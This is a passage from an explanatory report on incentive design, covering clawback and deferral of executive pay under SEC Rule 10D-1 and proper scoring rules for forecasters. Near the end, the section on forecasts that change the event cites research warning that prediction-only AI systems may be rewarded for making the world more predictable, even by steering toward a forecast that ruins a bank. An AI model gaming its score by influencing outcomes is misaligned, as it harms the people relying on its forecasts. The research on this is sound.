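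Hoffmann and colleagues would use capital requirements first, because bailouts are the source of the problem in their model. Shareholders with more of their own money at risk have more reason to pay staff to be careful. Moderate deferral could then supplement the capital rules for staff with good outside options. Thanassoulis and Tanaka (*Optimising pay regulations to correct for too-big-to-fail*, 2016) are less hopeful about capital, because in their model the incentive to gamble remains as long as the bank has any debt. The two results are compatible if extra capital reduces the bailout subsidy without removing it.

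In Thanassoulis and Tanaka's model, shareholders get round clawback by changing how the bonus depends on results, for example by paying nothing for mediocre results and a great deal for strong ones. Tanaka and Thanassoulis (2017) explain on a Bank of England staff blog that this need not cost the shareholders more on average. Limiting how steeply pay can rise with results would in theory stop them, but a bank could still promote executives who hit extraordinary targets and sack those who miss them.

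### Spindler's case against long-term pay

In *Hidden Costs of Mandatory Long-Term Compensation*, Spindler (2012) argues that reformers have overstated the benefits of long-term pay, even if shareholders find no way around it. One of his arguments concerns managers who receive shares every year. Suppose a manager earns one share a year for five years. Without restrictions, they can sell each share at the end of the year they earn it. With a three-year restriction, they sell the shares in years four to eight. Spindler points out that the restricted manager in year four has five shares still to sell, just like the unrestricted manager in year one. He concludes that incentives are largely the same unless the restriction is long compared with the manager's tenure.

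The example is weaker than it looks because it compares different years of the two managers' careers. In the final year, the unrestricted manager has one share left to sell and the restricted manager has four. If neither discounts the future, the restricted manager has at least as much at stake in every year. With a 20% discount rate, the restriction weakens incentives in the first two years but strengthens them in the last three, when a manager about to leave would otherwise have the least reason to care about the future.

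Spindler's point about clawback is stronger. Suppose a firm pays a salary of $6 and a bonus of $4 for good results. An executive who fakes good results in the first year and is found out in the second receives $10 and then $6. A firm with a clawback rule could pay a salary of $8, with a $2 bonus for good results and a $2 penalty if they are reversed. The cheat again receives $10 and then $6. The incentive comes from the $4 gap between the two years' pay, which does not change when part of the bonus is relabelled as salary. With a salary of $9 and a bonus and penalty of $1 each, the firm would still have a clawback rule, but the gap would be only $2 and cheating would be profitable.

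Longer deferral also exposes a manager to more swings in the share price that have nothing to do with their work. If the price follows a random walk, the spread of possible outcomes grows with the square root of the wait, so it is twice as wide after four years as after one. A risk-averse manager will want more pay for bearing that risk. They may also postpone a good project so that it matures closer to the date when they can sell their shares, or hold back good news until then. They might also reduce the bank's own risk by diversifying its business, while keeping the bets that would hurt every bank at once.

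Spindler's last objection is that a rule based only on long-term results can discard useful evidence. Suppose good managers always create a promising project that raises the share price in the first year, and bad managers never do. The project may still fail in the second year through bad luck, and pay that depends only on the final price would then treat an unlucky good manager like a bad one. If bad managers can fake the early rise, the later price becomes informative too, and Spindler accepts that pay should then depend on both prices. This objection is more to ignoring early results than to waiting. In the model in *Only Time Will Tell*, the evidence never gets worse with time, because a late bonus can depend on all the results so far, including the first year's.

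## Clawback of executive pay in the United States

Listed companies in the United States may pay executives their whole bonus at once, but must recover the excess if the accounts used to calculate it turn out to be wrong. UK banks instead hold back part of a bonus so that they can cancel it later. The US approach avoids most of the drawbacks of delaying pay, but it covers much less of what can go wrong.

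Congress mandated clawback policies in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, after the financial crisis. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, proposed a rule in 2015 and adopted it in October 2022 as Rule 10D-1. The SEC's *Listing Standards for Recovery of Erroneously Awarded Compensation* (2022) explains that the rule requires stock exchanges to delist any company that does not adopt and follow a clawback policy.

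### How Rule 10D-1 works

The process begins with an accounting restatement, in which a company corrects an error in financial statements it has already published. A "Big R" restatement corrects an error that was material to the earlier statements, which means it would have mattered to a reasonable investor. A "little r" restatement corrects an error that was immaterial in earlier years but would distort this year's accounts if the company ignored it or corrected it all at once. The SEC gives the example of a company that overstates a liability by $20 a year for five years. No single year's error is material, but correcting everything in year five would add $80 of profit that belongs to earlier years, so the company has to revise those years.

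The policy covers incentive pay for the three full financial years before the date when the board concluded, or reasonably should have concluded, that the company had to restate its accounts. If a court or regulator ordered the restatement earlier, the three years are counted back from the date of that order. For example, if a company whose financial year ends in December reaches this conclusion in November 2024, the policy covers incentive pay for 2021, 2022 and 2023, even if the corrected accounts come out in January 2025. Pay is assigned to the year in which the executive met the financial target, regardless of when the company pays it.

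Congress wrote the three-year limit into the law. One respondent asked for at least five years because errors can take a long time to surface, but the SEC kept to the statute. If an American company discovers an error that has run for five years, its executives may keep the extra pay they received in the first two. UK banks must be able to claw back bonuses for seven years.

Current and former executive officers must repay the excess whether or not they caused the error or knew about it. An earlier law, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, covered only chief executives and finance chiefs, and only where there had been misconduct. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2015) note in *Substitution between Real and Accruals-Based Earnings Management* that the SEC rarely used that power, probably because it had limited resources and misconduct was hard to prove. The SEC no longer has to prove misconduct under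 the newer rule, but honest executives can lose pay over someone else's mistake.

### A bonus on $100 million of profit

Suppose a company reports a profit of $100 million and later restates it to $80 million. The company must recover the difference between the bonus it paid and the bonus it would have paid on $80 million. The table uses invented figures to show how much that difference depends on the bonus formula.

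| Bonus formula | Paid on $100m | Due on $80m | Amount to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of profit | $1,000,000 | $800,000 | $200,000 |
| $1m if profit reaches $90m | $1,000,000 | nothing | $1,000,000 |
| $1m if profit reaches $75m | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | nothing |

The company ignores tax when it calculates the excess. An executive who paid 40% tax on the extra $200,000 kept only $120,000, but has to return the full $200,000 and try to get the tax back from the government. If the bonus depended on the share price, the company has to estimate how much the error raised the price. It can leave the money uncollected only in a few situations, such as when outside lawyers and advisers would cost more than the amount owed.

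Because the company recovers only the excess, the rule is a weak deterrent on its own. An executive who could gain $200,000 by inflating profit, with a 30% chance that the company restates in time to recover it, would still keep $140,000 on average. Even if detection were certain, clawback would do little more than cancel the gain. Deterrence therefore also depends on lawsuits, enforcement action and the risk of dismissal.

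### A wrong report or a bad result

Suppose the $100 million was correct, but much of it came from loans that go bad two years later and cost the company $300 million. If the original accounts made proper use of the facts available at the time, there is no error to correct, so the company does not restate them and Rule 10D-1 lets the executives keep their bonuses. The rule corrects the measurement of a past result, much as a developer might re-score a model's past outputs after finding a mistake in the grading. It does not adjust pay for later events.

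The rule also generally exempts salaries, shares that vest simply because the executive stays in the job, bonuses that the board awards purely at its discretion, and bonuses for operational goals such as opening a certain number of stores. Companies could therefore reduce the amount at risk by shifting pay into these forms. The SEC included bonuses based on share prices partly because it feared that kind of response.

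These limits would have mattered in the Wells Fargo scandal over unauthorised accounts. A bonus for opening accounts is much like the SEC's example of a bonus for opening stores. Wells Fargo's board took back pay from senior executives in 2016 and 2017 without needing a restatement. Rule 10D-1 did not exist at the time, and it would not have required the board to act.

New York City's pension funds asked the SEC to also require recovery from executives responsible for conduct that caused significant financial or reputational harm. The final rule does not require this, but companies can still adopt such broader policies. A board with discretion can respond to harm that never shows up as an accounting error, but it can also decide to do nothing. The SEC left boards little discretion over restatements because it inferred that Congress did not expect companies to pursue the money voluntarily.

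### Eight recoveries in 2025

American companies now tick a box on the front of their annual reports if the accounts correct an earlier error, and a second box if the correction required them to work out whether executives had been overpaid. National Law Review's *SEC Compensation Recovery Rule* (2026) gives counts by the research service Deep Quarry. In 2024, 289 companies ticked the first box and 53 the second, and companies invoked their mandatory recovery policies in two cases. In 2025, the figures were 235, 90 and eight, and another four companies said they were still working out whether they had anything to recover.

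The sums recovered can also be small. In April 2025, the department store chain Macy's recovered $600,000 in executive bonuses after misclassifying more than $150 million of delivery expenses over three years, according to University of Colorado Boulder's *After new SEC rule, companies are strengthening accounting—not executive pay*.

One innocent explanation for the low numbers is that many corrections don't affect bonuses. In the SEC's example of the overstated liability, the company had originally reported too little profit, so its executives would owe nothing. Other executives may have had no bonus tied to the restated figure, or may still have met their targets after the correction.

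The rule is also new, and restatements often take years to surface, according to Bryce Schonberger, an accounting researcher at Colorado. National Law Review suggests that more companies may report a recovery analysis as more restatements fall fully within the period the rule covers. Recoveries rose from two to eight in a year when fewer companies reported corrections, which fits this explanation.

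Some companies may instead be avoiding the trigger. By 2020, about 76% of restatements were "little r" restatements. The SEC cites a working paper by Rachel Thompson, who found that companies with clawback policies were more likely to classify their errors as "little r". The 2015 proposal would have covered only "Big R" restatements, and the SEC added "little r" restatements partly to stop companies from manipulating the distinction. But a company can still correct an error in the current year's accounts, without a restatement, if it judges the error immaterial to both the old accounts and the new ones. The SEC relies on auditors, audit committees and the threat of enforcement to keep companies honest when they make that judgement.

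These counts can't show how much each explanation contributes, because a company whose executives received no excess pay is counted the same way as one that misjudged an error to avoid checking for excess pay. The fall in reported corrections isn't good evidence that the rule is deterring errors either, because 2024 was an unusual year. The SEC sanctioned the audit firm BF Borgers that May, and new auditors then found errors in its former clients' accounts. Those errors probably raised the 2024 count, which would explain part of the fall.

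The reporting requirements may soon change. The SEC's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026) proposes simplifying what companies publish about pay and has a section on the disclosure of clawbacks. It would not amend Rule 10D-1, so companies would still have to recover excess pay. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026) says the SEC issued the proposal on 13 November and existing requirements remain in force while it takes comments. If the SEC adopts a final version in 2027, most companies would first have to follow it in 2029.

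### More accountants and higher share prices

Dambra, Pawliczek and Schonberger looked for better evidence of deterrence in a 2025 working paper. Using data from 2019 to 2024, they compared companies that the rule forced to adopt a clawback policy with companies that already had one. The first group hired more accounting staff, paid higher audit fees and published their earnings sooner.

The researchers found that companies did not protect executives by raising their pay or moving it away from performance, although critics had expected them to. *Research suggests SEC rule to curb CEO pay improves financial reporting* (Richter, 2025) reports that some companies even tied more of the chief executive's pay to measures subject to clawback. The participation constraint normally implies higher pay in return for the added risk. Executives may have thought the risk was slight, or the spending on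 accountants may have reduced it. If the spending reduced it, shareholders are still paying for the clawback, but through audit fees instead of higher salaries.

Extra accountants and more expensive audits should prevent some errors, but they are only a measure of effort. Schonberger says the rule's full effect on misreporting will take time to see. The comparison may also understate that effect, because companies that already had policies often had to strengthen them.

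Investors seem to have liked the rule. Dambra and his co-authors found that the share prices of affected companies rose about 1% to 2% around key SEC announcements. In *The Value Implications of Mandatory Clawback Provisions*, Bakke, Mahmudi and Virani (2025) found that when the proposed rule was announced, shares of companies without clawbacks gained 0.6% more than expected, while those of companies that already had them showed no significant gain.

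For a company worth $10 billion, a 0.6% rise is $60 million, or a hundred times what Macy's recovered. Investors must have expected most of the benefit to come from better reporting or better management, and very little from recovered bonuses. The gains were largest at companies without clawbacks whose managers were more powerful. One possible reason these companies had not adopted a valuable policy themselves is that their managers were able to block it. But the price rise only reflects what investors expected, and they could have been wrong about how executives would respond.

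### Cutting spending to reach the target

Chan and colleagues studied how executives responded to clawback policies that companies adopted voluntarily before the SEC's rule. The number of non-financial companies in their sample with such policies rose from 19 in 2005 to 444 in 2009. Earlier research had found fewer restatements after companies adopted clawbacks. But the economist David Denis objected that managers who stand to lose money from a restatement have a reason not to disclose one, so fewer restatements do not necessarily mean that the accounts have improved.

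Chan and colleagues therefore looked at two ways of raising profit that often lead to no restatement. The first uses accruals, the entries that make profit differ from cash received and paid. Some accruals depend on estimates, such as how many customers will not pay their bills, and an optimistic estimate raises this year's profit. Auditors may later challenge the estimate. The second changes what the company does, for example by cutting research or advertising, or by offering discounts to bring sales forward. This can damage the business, but the accounts remain correct, so auditors have no error to find.

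The researchers matched 236 companies that adopted clawbacks with 236 similar companies that did not, and used data from 2000 to 2009 to compare how the two groups changed. They estimated each company's expected accruals and spending from its industry, sales and assets, and treated unexplained differences from the actual figures as a sign of manipulation.

Unexplained accruals that raised profit fell from an average of 7.4% of assets to 5.5% at companies with clawbacks, but only from 7.6% to 7.4% at matched companies. However, discretionary spending at the companies with clawbacks fell by about 2.4% of assets relative to the matched companies. About 58% of companies with clawbacks switched from accruals to cutting actual spending or similar measures, compared with 30% of matched companies. The spending figure combines research, advertising and general overheads, so it does not show how much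 the companies cut research.

The researchers found a slight increase in the two kinds of manipulation combined, but it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The shift was concentrated in companies with strong growth prospects and in those with many short-term institutional investors. Managers at these companies are under more pressure to meet quarterly and annual targets. Other companies showed no clear effect.

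The spending cuts might have been good management, so Chan and colleagues checked how the companies performed afterwards. Companies that relied more on real cuts and similar measures in the year they adopted a clawback had a 1.9 percentage point rise in return on assets relative to the comparison companies, but lost 1.8 points over the following three years. Their share returns were 4.5 points better at first, but 9.5 points worse over the next three years. The drop in profitability is statistically significant after two years, but both three-year results fall just short of conventional significance.

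Companies chose whether to adopt clawback policies, so matching can't remove every difference between adopters and non-adopters. Many also adopted them around the financial crisis, when there were other reasons to cut spending. But the matched companies went through the same crisis, and the reversal in profits is what one would expect if managers had sacrificed later results. The clawback made it riskier to meet a profit target with doubtful accounting but left the target in place. More accountants would not have solved this problem, because the accounts were accurate.

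### When it is better not to wait

A clawback based on later results could have caught those gains when they reversed. *The Relative Efficiency of Clawback Provisions in Compensation Contracts* (Levine and Smith, 2010) models whether such a clawback is worth the cost. In the model, a manager's effort makes a good project more likely. At the end of the first period, the accounts give an early indication of whether the project is good, and in the second period it either produces cash or doesn't. A bad project may look good in the accounts, and a good project may produce no cash through bad luck.

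The company can pay a bonus as soon as the accounts look good, or hold it until the second period and reduce or cancel it if the cash does not arrive. Levine and Smith call the second option a clawback, though it is closer to malus. The manager is risk-averse and, as in Hoffmann and colleagues' model, impatient.

Whether the company should wait for the cash result before paying the manager depends on how impatient the manager is and how much that result adds to what the accounts already show. The table applies Levine and Smith's formulas to three invented cases in which careful work produces a good project 60% of the time and the manager cannot manipulate the accounts. The last column gives the minimum weight the manager must put on satisfaction from later pay, relative to immediate pay, for waiting to be worthwhile.

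| Chance that a bad project looks good in the accounts | Chance that a good project produces no cash | Weight needed on later pay |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 67% |
| 10% | 10% | 92% |
| 10% | 40% | 98% |

The company should delay the bonus, even for a fairly impatient manager, when the accounts are unreliable and the cash is a good guide. If the accounts are reliable and the cash depends heavily on luck, it should pay the bonus at once, even to a manager who discounts later pay by only 3%. If it waits anyway in this second case, it should cancel only part of the bonus after a bad result, because cancelling all of it would make the manager's pay depend too much on luck.

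This is a reasonable argument for the SEC's narrow trigger. If a company recovers pay only after an accounting error, its executives don't have to wait for their pay or lose it because of a recession. The company gives up the information in later results, but in the model, using that information sometimes does more harm than good.

The possibility of manipulation strengthens the case for waiting, because it makes the early accounts less reliable. In the model, the best contract with a clawback always removes the incentive to manipulate. But if the manager is impatient enough and manipulation is easy, the company may do better to pay at once and tolerate some manipulation. Levine and Smith assume that manipulation doesn't change later cash. Cutting useful research reduces later cash, so a clawback tied to it would discourage such cuts, an effect their model omits.

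## Scoring rules for forecasters

Forecasting looks easier to reward than banking or management. A forecaster states a probability, and a formula scores it against what happens. Unlike most pay schemes, proper scoring rules come with a proof that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. But the proof depends on conditions that forecasters often don't meet.

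### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, and someone who always says 50% always scores 0.25. The logarithmic score is −ln of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so the same 90% forecast scores 0.11 if the event happens and 2.30 if it doesn't. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) uses both scores as training rewards for language models, and credits the first to Brier (1950) and the second to Good (1952).

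Let *p* be the probability that the forecaster believes and *r* the one they report. Their expected Brier score is

*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)².

The term *p*(1 − *p*) doesn't depend on the report. The other term is the squared gap between report and belief, which is zero if the forecaster is honest and positive otherwise. Any dishonest report therefore gives a worse expected score, which makes the rule "strictly" proper. The logarithmic score has the same property, because −*p* ln *r* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *r*) is lowest at *r* = *p*.

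The square is essential because the plain distance between forecast and outcome, though simpler, is linear in the reported probability. The table shows the expected score under each formula for a forecaster who believes the probability is 70%.

| Report | Brier score | Logarithmic score | Linear score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| 80% | 0.22 | 0.64 | 0.38 |
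| 90% | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | infinite | 0.30 |

Under a linear score, a forecaster who thinks an event is more likely than not gets the best expected score by reporting a probability of 100%. The rule would teach forecasters to hide their doubts, even though it looks like a reasonable measure of accuracy.

Proper scores also give forecasters a reason to learn more. Someone with no idea whether an event will happen expects a Brier score of 0.25. If a day's research would move their estimate to either 10% or 90%, their expected score improves to 0.09. Whether the research is worth doing depends on how much the sponsor pays for the improvement.

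The two proper scores differ most for rare events. If an event happens after one forecaster gave it a 1% chance and another gave it 0.1%, their Brier scores are almost the same, at 0.980 and 0.998, but their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 6.9. In *False Dichotomy Alert*, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) suggest logarithmic scoring where the aim is to avoid missing unlikely disasters.

The proof makes three assumptions. First, forecasters want the best expected score, rather than something else such as first place. Second, they cannot affect the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that most research takes the second assumption for granted, although McCarthy stated it explicitly in 1956. Third, the outcome arrives while the forecaster still cares about the score.

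### Prizes for first place

Sponsors rarely pay forecasters according to their scores. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, point out that most real forecasting takes place in contests, which attract more attention than small payments to everyone and are easier to administer. Netflix offered $1 million for the best predictions of how users would rate films. The Good Judgment Project, a large geopolitical forecasting tournament, gave the top 2% of its forecasters the title of "superforecaster" and paid for their travel to a conference.

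A contest changes what a forecaster should report, even if the organisers rank entries by a proper score. In an example from Witkowski and colleagues, one forecaster believes an event has an 80% chance of happening and another believes it has a 90% chance. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which they think has a 20% chance. If the first reports 95% instead, they win if the event happens, which they think has an 80% chance, but their expected Brier score gets slightly worse, from 0.16 to about 0.18.

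Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, showed that a forecaster who wants to beat a rival should usually exaggerate towards 0% or 100%. Forecasters whose private beliefs are well calibrated can therefore look overconfident. Competition weakened the effect of malus in much the same way in the Bank of England's experiments.

Contestants do behave like this. The website Kaggle runs an annual contest to predict American college basketball results. Andrew Landgraf, who won in 2017, told Kaggle that he had modelled the other entrants' likely submissions as well as the games. He then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five. The organisers therefore got a forecast designed to win a prize, and some of Landgraf's effort went into predicting his rivals instead of the basketball.

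Better scoring formulas can't solve this, because Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest that chooses its winner deterministically can always make honesty strictly best. Such a contest has a limited number of possible results, while a forecaster can report any probability between 0% and 100%, so some changes in the report don't affect who wins.

Awarding a prize by lottery can give competing forecasters a reason to report honestly. The lottery builds on a rule from *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* (Kilgour and Gerchak, 2004), which pays each forecaster according to how far their score beats the average of the others. In one version for two forecasters, each starts with a 50% chance of the prize. Half the difference between their Brier scores is then added to the chance of the forecaster with the better score and subtracted from the other's. Suppose a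 forecaster believes an event is 80% likely and their rival reports 70% or 90%. By their own estimate, the forecaster has a 50.5% chance of winning if they report 80%, but only 49.4% if they report 95%.

The drawback is that the prize is now close to a coin toss. If the event happens, a forecaster who said 90% has only a 51.5% chance of beating one who said 80%. Witkowski and colleagues prove that, under mild technical conditions, no other contest that rewards honesty is better at picking the more accurate of two forecasters from a single event. Over many events, the organiser can run a separate lottery for each and give the prize to whoever wins most often. With enough events, this picks the best forecaster almost every time. However, it guarantees honesty only if the forecasters treat the events as unrelated, so that news about one would not change their view of another.

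Exaggeration can sometimes help the sponsor. In a model by Lichtendahl and two co-authors, a simple average of exaggerated forecasts is more accurate than a simple average of honest ones. This can happen when each forecaster has only part of the evidence, which makes the average of their honest forecasts too cautious. Witkowski and colleagues reply that better ways of combining forecasts already correct for this excess caution, and work best when the forecasts are honest.

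### Forecasters who don't follow the score

Even without rivals, forecasters may not respond to a proper score as the theory predicts. The Brier score penalizes small lies only lightly. If a sponsor pays $10 for a perfect forecast and nothing for the worst possible one, a forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely but reports 80% loses 10 cents on average.

Explaining a scoring rule to forecasters may not make their reports more truthful, even if the rule is proper in theory. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (2022), Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson tested a version of the quadratic rule that pays in chances of winning a prize. Participants who were told about the incentives reported their beliefs less truthfully than those who weren't, and their errors tended towards the middle of the scale.

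A commercial weather service also has a plausible reason to overstate the chance of rain, since its audience may resent getting soaked more than carrying an umbrella for nothing. Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, checked about 169,000 forecasts that the American broadcaster published for 42 places between November 2004 and January 2006. When The Weather Channel gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day, it rained only 5.5% of the time. Its same-day forecasts averaged 23%, but rain fell on 18% of occasions, and from April to September the gap was nearly nine percentage points.

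Bickel and Kim point to the channel's forecasting software as a cause, although this pattern also fits the story about umbrellas. The channel's meteorologists chose a description, such as "partly cloudy" or "isolated thunder", and the software changed the underlying probabilities as little as possible to match it. Every probability up to 29% counted as dry, so the software seems to have treated them as nearly equivalent. Same-day forecasts between 40% and 90% were well calibrated, which is hard to explain if the channel was simply exaggerating the chance of rain to make people carry umbrellas.

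The study is therefore weak evidence that customers' preferences distort forecasts. It does show that fast outcomes aren't enough to correct a bias, because somebody has to compute the scores and then change how the forecasts are made. Anyone could have checked these forecasts within a day, yet the bias lasted throughout the study's 14 months.

The Weather Channel's forecasts look better in later data. *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011) used almost 13 million forecasts from three providers for 2008 to 2010. In its regional tables *TWC Central* and *TWC Southeast*, it rained after 18% and 17% of the channel's 20% forecasts. But these figures cover forecasts made one to nine days ahead, so they can't show whether the channel had fixed its same-day bias.

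### Forecasts that change the event

People often ask for a forecast so they can act on it, and their actions may change the outcome. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a newspaper that publishes the chance of a bank run. Readers who see a high number withdraw their money, which makes a run more likely.

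Suppose each extra percentage point in the published forecast raises the true chance of a run by a quarter of a point, and a forecast of 70% would be exactly right. (The numbers are invented, but Oesterheld and colleagues use the same linear form in their simulations.) An honest forecaster reports 70% and expects a Brier score of 0.21. Reporting 80% raises the true chance to 72.5%, so the forecast is 7.5 points too high. But the expected score improves to 0.205, because a run is now more certain and so easier to predict.

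The Brier score rewards forecasters both for being accurate and for making the world more predictable. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, under fairly general conditions, the report with the best expected score is almost never exactly honest. In their simulations, errors of more than 5 to 10 percentage points were common. The simulations use simple artificial worlds, so they don't show how large the errors would be for a real newspaper or central bank.

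Sometimes several different forecasts would each prove accurate. In one version of the bank example, this is true of 10%, 60% and 90%, which have expected Brier scores of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09. A forecaster choosing among them on score alone would avoid 60% but have no reason to prefer 10%, which probably keeps the bank open, to 90%, which probably makes it fail.

If an event is yes-or-no and the sponsor knows a limit on how strongly the forecast can affect it, the sponsor can choose a proper score that makes the error as small as it likes. But the stakes then become wildly uneven. A human forecaster might have millions of dollars riding on accuracy when the probability is near two-thirds, but only a few cents when it is near one-half. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every scoring rule with this guarantee has a similar defect, and that no proper rule can provide the guarantee when there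 are three or more possible outcomes. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, constructs a simple class of rules that removes the incentive to manipulate, but for a narrower model that includes audits.

Another approach is to stop rewarding the forecaster for influencing the event. The sponsor observes what happens after a forecast, treats the observed frequency as fixed, and adjusts the next forecast to match it. In the bank example, a forecast of 80% leads to a true chance of 72.5%. A forecast of 72.5% leads to about 70.6%, and repeating the process brings the forecast to 70%. Oesterheld and colleagues are concerned with AI systems because some researchers have proposed systems that only make predictions as a safer alternative to ones that pursue goals. The adjusted forecasts are accurate, but if several forecasts would come true, the starting point may determine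 which one the process reaches, and it could still be the one that ruins the bank.

### Accuracy over months and decades

Between 2011 and 2015 the US intelligence community sponsored the forecasting tournaments that produced the superforecasters. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers report that the Good Judgment team's methods won, with average Brier scores (lower is better) 25% to 70% below those of the official control group, rival research teams and a prediction market for analysts with access to classified information. The scores covered more than 400 questions over four years.

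The organisers chose questions that would resolve soon, to give forecasters rapid feedback. They also picked events that experts thought had between a 10% and a 90% chance of happening, since very easy or very hard questions reveal little about skill. They therefore chose the time horizon for ease of scoring, and left out many important questions because the answers would come too late. The PRA, by contrast, had data on when harm at banks comes to light.

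One score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, even on short questions. *The forecasting proficiency test*, by a participant in the original project, estimates that it takes about 100 questions to distinguish skill from lucky guesses. Participants spent nine months building a sufficient record. The wait cost them little money, but meanwhile the sponsor could not be sure whose forecasts to trust.

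Evidence about longer horizons is scarce. Open Philanthropy notes that many old long-range forecasts are too vague to score, and that checking a precise one may require a statistic that a government agency no longer publishes. The best evidence comes from forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored these forecasts in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2024), after the last period ended in 2022.

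The questions concerned which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers and which borders would change. On nuclear weapons, specialists had an average Brier score of 0.034, against 0.057 for other forecasters, and gave fewer false alarms. On borders, specialists scored 0.097 and the others 0.092, a difference that could easily be chance. Error grew with the time horizon in both areas, but about two and a half times as fast for borders.

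Brier scores can rise over longer periods even if forecasters are just as skilled, because more borders change in 25 years than in five and there is more to get wrong. Over 25 years, 9 of the 40 border questions ended in a change. A forecaster who knew that total, but not which borders would change, could have given every border a 22.5% chance of changing and scored 0.174. The actual forecasters, who didn't know the total, did modestly better, scoring about 0.15.

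Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge the study's weaknesses. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they spent about a minute on each country. They could answer only in steps of ten percentage points, and 65% of their answers were zero. The researchers also chose subjects that change slowly, to give forecasters a fair chance. The results therefore show that some long-range foresight is possible on favourable questions, but not how common it is.

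Another difficulty is that a single outcome can't establish which group of forecasters had the better estimate. In 1997, proliferation specialists gave an average probability of 11% that a nuclear weapon would be used in combat within 25 years, and the other forecasters gave 18%. No weapon was used, so the specialists scored better. If one had been used, they would have scored worse. The same people also gave forecasts for 50 and 100 years, which will resolve in 2047 and 2097.

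A score that arrives after 25 years does little to motivate the forecaster. At a discount rate of 10%, a $1,000 prize payable in 25 years is worth $92 today. A prize ten times as large would restore the incentive in theory, but the forecaster would still have to trust that the sponsor will exist and pay when the prize is due.

### Predicting another group's forecast

For questions like these, *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a substitute for the outcome. The organiser recruits forecasters with good track records, divides them into two groups that can't communicate, and pays each person for coming close to the other group's median forecast. Scores are available as soon as everyone has answered. The method also works for questions that no future event will settle, such as how many lives a policy would have saved if a government had adopted it.

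The idea is that the easiest way to predict a careful group's answer is to study the question carefully oneself. But forecasters could also agree without studying it. If they are asked how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and everyone expects everyone else to answer zero, zero wins the prize. So does the first number in a web search, if everyone expects the others to use it. Karger and colleagues show that the careful answer is the only stable one if the forecasters know that at least one of them will always study the question carefully, and believe that anyone who does so will reach the same answer. The second condition is demanding for a question like the one about pandemics.

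To check the method, the researchers first tested it on questions with real answers. In early June 2021, 1,284 people recruited online forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including COVID-19 cases, the oil price and the temperature in Sydney. One group competed for prizes based on Brier scores. Another, the reciprocal group, competed to match a panel of superforecasters, and a control group had no incentive to be accurate. On the main measure, where lower is better, the median scores were −0.53 for the Brier group, −0.52 for the reciprocal group and −0.34 for the control group. On a second measure, which used each person's full range of estimates, the Brier group did slightly but significantly better than the reciprocal group.

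This is encouraging, but the prizes went to the five best people in each group, so the Brier group was also in a contest and did not have the incentives of a proper scoring rule. More importantly, the superforecasters whom the reciprocal group tried to match were competing on accuracy. On a question that never resolves, nobody in either group has that incentive to be accurate.

The second test came closer to the intended use. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 and how much each of 13 policies or policy packages would reduce the 2020 death toll. The two teams' rankings of the policies were similar, with a correlation of 0.83. Some of the rankings matched later research, such as the low rankings of contact tracing and of a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people. But the forecasters expected a three-week stay-at-home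 order to do more than any other single policy, while several later studies found weak evidence for such orders, though the orders studied were often less strict.

The forecasts of total deaths are easier to check. The combined median was 280,000 for 2020 and about 110,000 for 2021. The United States reported nearly 379,000 deaths in 2020 and almost 317,000 in the first nine months of 2021. Reciprocal scoring would have paid these forecasters well for agreeing with one another, even though their median for 2021 was too low by a factor of nearly three.

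Reciprocal scoring lacks this correction by events, and it discourages forecasters from using what only they know. A forecaster whose private evidence points to 40%, but who expects the other group to say 10%, scores best by reporting 10%. Karger and colleagues answer that large teams make private evidence rare. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, there is only a 0.5% chance that they all miss it. But people who read the same newspapers and use the same models don't search independently. Even if one member finds the evidence, the team's median won't move unless most of the team believes it.

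After the COVID-19 tournament, 7 of the 19 people who completed an anonymous survey said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief. The average difference was small (about 15%). The organisers can make collusion harder by keeping team membership secret, and can discourage laziness by having outside judges assess forecasters' written reasons. But those judges would again be rating how the work looks before anyone knows the outcome.

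Reciprocal scoring resembles approval-based feedback more than outcome-grounded reward, because other people's opinions determine the score. It differs from a popularity contest in that the panel has a record on earlier questions that resolved. The method assumes that forecasters who were accurate over months are also worth imitating over decades. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend it for long-range risks in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, but allow that the gains in knowledge may be modest and limited to the next one to five years. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers acknowledged in 2022 that no one had tested whether the methods that produced superforecasters could also produce teams able to cope with rare, extreme events.

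## Performance pay for family doctors in the United Kingdom

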